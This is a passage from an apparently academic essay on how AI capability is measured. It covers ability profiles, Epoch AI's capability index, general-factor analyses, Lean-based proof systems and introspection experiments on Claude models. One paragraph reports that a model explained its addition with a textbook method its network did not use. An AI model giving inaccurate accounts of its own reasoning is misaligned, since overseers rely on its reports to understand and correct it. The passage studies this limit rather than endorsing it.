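| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

General knowledge includes common sense, tested with questions such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. GPT-4 already got full marks for common sense. Neither model got any marks for storing new long-term memories. A model could answer questions about a whole book that a user put into the conversation, but it retained nothing from it after the conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions".

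The profile is the best argument for the method. If a model gets 10 for mathematics and 0 for memory storage, engineers can see what to work on. The total is much less useful, as Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn. A system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would be a kind of amnesiac. The total also depends on the chosen weights. If memory storage counted for as much as the other nine abilities put together, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to about 32. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes a similar objection to simple averaging, since in people a severe weakness in one ability usually impairs the whole. It compares several ways of averaging, including the geometric mean, which is stricter than the ordinary average. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so it is zero for GPT-5, which has a zero among its scores.

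The choice of ten abilities is also open to question. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which still relied on the 2025 scores in November 2026, lists 16 broad abilities from the psychological literature, including smell, touch and the control of movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left these out because they wanted to test the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. Dreyfus would have rejected this separation of mind from body.

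A deeper difficulty is that psychologists found the abilities by studying how people differ. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that validating a test on people cannot show that it measures the same property in a machine. Repeating a list of digits backwards is a fair test of a person's working memory because people have narrow and similar limits, which affect much else that they do. A machine may repeat the list perfectly and still lose track of a plot. The *ADELE technical blog* adds that machines may need different tests from people, just as children need different tests from adults. Supporters can reply that the definition requires only that a machine can do what an educated person can, whatever goes on inside it. That reply justifies using the definition as a checklist, but it gives no reason to call the ten items the components of the machine's intelligence.

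### One number for every model

The research group Epoch AI started from the machines' own results. Its Capabilities Index rests on a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed for comparing models that have not taken the same tests. A benchmark here is a standard set of test questions. Each model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and

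expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

This is essentially the Elo formula with a benchmark in place of an opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the two models would score about 17 and 93 per cent.

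The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding the same amount to both does not change the predictions. Stretching the scale does not change them either, if the slopes shrink to match. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero, and chose the difficulty of WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun puzzles like the one about the trophy. The published index uses different units, which according to *Frontier Lag* (2026) are set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared.

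A straight line on this scale does not show that the machines improve by equal amounts. In *General capability* (August 2026), Lewis argued that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which one more point always means the same amount better, as one more degree Celsius means the same amount hotter. Without such a scale, he thinks, claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall have no definite meaning. He is right about the size of the steps, but a scale that only ranks models can still show that one has overtaken another.

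Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot really capture a model's capabilities, but they defend using one because it works well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the fitted numbers account for about 81 per cent of the variation in scores, though this is partly circular because the same scores went into the fit. A better test used a measure that was not part of the fit, the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. Ho and colleagues estimated the relation between capability and task length from some of the models and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of task length.

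### Do machines have a general factor?

Machines may have something like Spearman's g. Krakauer found that a single component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores among 19 models tested on the same five benchmarks. The usual figure in tests of people is 40 to 60 per cent.

Much of this comes from comparing models of different ages. Among children from five to fifteen, those with bigger feet know more words, because both increase with age. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, his figure fell to 77 per cent. It also fell between periods, from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77 per cent among those released in the following six months. He thinks companies had begun to specialise, and he concludes that machines are moving away from a single general intelligence and that people should ask how many dimensions machines' abilities have.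 Each period included only seven models, so these results are only suggestive.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, used more data, a set of results from July 2026, and fixed his hypotheses in advance. For the 96 model versions with results on all twelve of his benchmarks, the standard statistical rule gave one factor. But when he hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others, three factors did slightly better than one, though this advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* similarly reports one large component and a small, doubtful second one. Models that score high on the second component are good at carrying out long tasks but bad at vision and mathematics, and it is named after Anthropic's Claude models.

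Critics of AGI as a single target and defenders of a rough scale can both claim support. Most of the differences between models so far lie along one dimension, but the remaining differences still matter to somebody choosing a model for a particular job. The common dimension need not have a single cause inside the models, since companies trained them on much the same text and wanted them to be good at everything. This weakens the support it gives to Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion, which requires abilities to keep rising together, because so far they have done so while people were trying to raise them all.

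### Proofs that a machine can check

Formal symbols have not gone away. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which mathematicians write statements and proofs so exactly that a computer can check every step. Modus ponens looks like this:

theorem mp (P Q : Prop) (h : P → Q) (p : P) : Q := h p

Here h is a proof that P implies Q, p is a proof of P, and "h p" applies h to p to produce a proof of Q. If the writer types "p h" instead, Lean rejects it. Lean checks only the form of the expressions, as a player does in Haugeland's token games.

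In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school mathematicians. People first translated the problems into Lean. A network trained on millions of formal problems then proposed steps, and Lean checked them. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a companion program solved the geometry problem. Together they earned 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The programs took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

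Systems that pair a neural network with the proof checker Lean generate and test candidate steps, as Newell and Simon described in 1976, but they use learned weights where the Logic Theorist used rules of thumb. The network selects which of the endless possible steps to try, and Lean catches false proofs that read well. Lean does not check whether a formal statement means the same as the original problem, so somebody has to check the translation. Machines can also find proofs without a formal checker. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary English, which mathematicians then had to mark.

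Astra also used symbols without being asked to when it played the ARC-AGI-3 games, writing notes in its own shorthand. One reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, what he is carrying and the direction he faces. In McCarthy's terms, these three properties would be fluents and the turn would be a situation. Another note lists actions to carry out in order. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, it wrote a maze solver, a model of how the guards move, and a program to compare its predictions with what happened.

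Newell and Simon had left open how a system could construct its own representation of a problem. Here a system did so in games that nobody had described to it, which is some of the best evidence yet that symbolic descriptions are useful to a general problem solver. It is not evidence that the network works by manipulating symbols throughout, since a system can write symbolic notes without processing information that way internally. The games also suit such notes unusually well, because they proceed in turns and every action has a definite result.

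### What a model can report about itself

A language model's account of its own thinking may be informative, as the accounts of Newell and Simon's students were, but it may also imitate how people describe their thinking, since the model learned language from them. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the answer, while another determined that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the textbook method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens, which the network had not used.

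Personality questionnaires written for people are unreliable when given to language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews attempts to use them. Some models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and in one study, rewording the questions could nearly reverse a model's profile. If a person answered this way, a psychologist would discard the form rather than infer an unusual personality.

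Lindsey then looked for a case in which he knew what the right report would be. In "Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models" (2025), he recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces inside a model, such as the pattern for text in capital letters. He added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. In the successful trials, the model reported one and named something like loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, did this in about a fifth of trials under the best conditions. When Lindsey added no pattern, the models almost never reported an injected thought.

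The robot that heard its own voice in 2015 needed outside evidence to learn about itself. Claude's correct reports depended on a state inside the network, as Cassie's records of its own actions did, but no programmer had built the connection between the state and the report. But Claude's ability to report such states is unreliable, and the experiment tested it with states that would never arise in ordinary use. A mechanism that detects unusual activity might explain the results without a general model of the self. The same model could also notice an injected concept and be wrong about how it adds, much as people can report a pain correctly and be wrong about why they chose one job over another.

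None of this settles whether there is anything it is like to be the model. A functionalist would want to know what else the injected state does, such as whether it changes what the model seeks or avoids, which Lindsey's experiment did not test. Even testing this would not satisfy someone who agrees with Nagel. Both would have less reason to trust the model's reports of experience than a person's, because its training text is full of people describing their experiences, and a network without experiences would have learned to write the same sentences.
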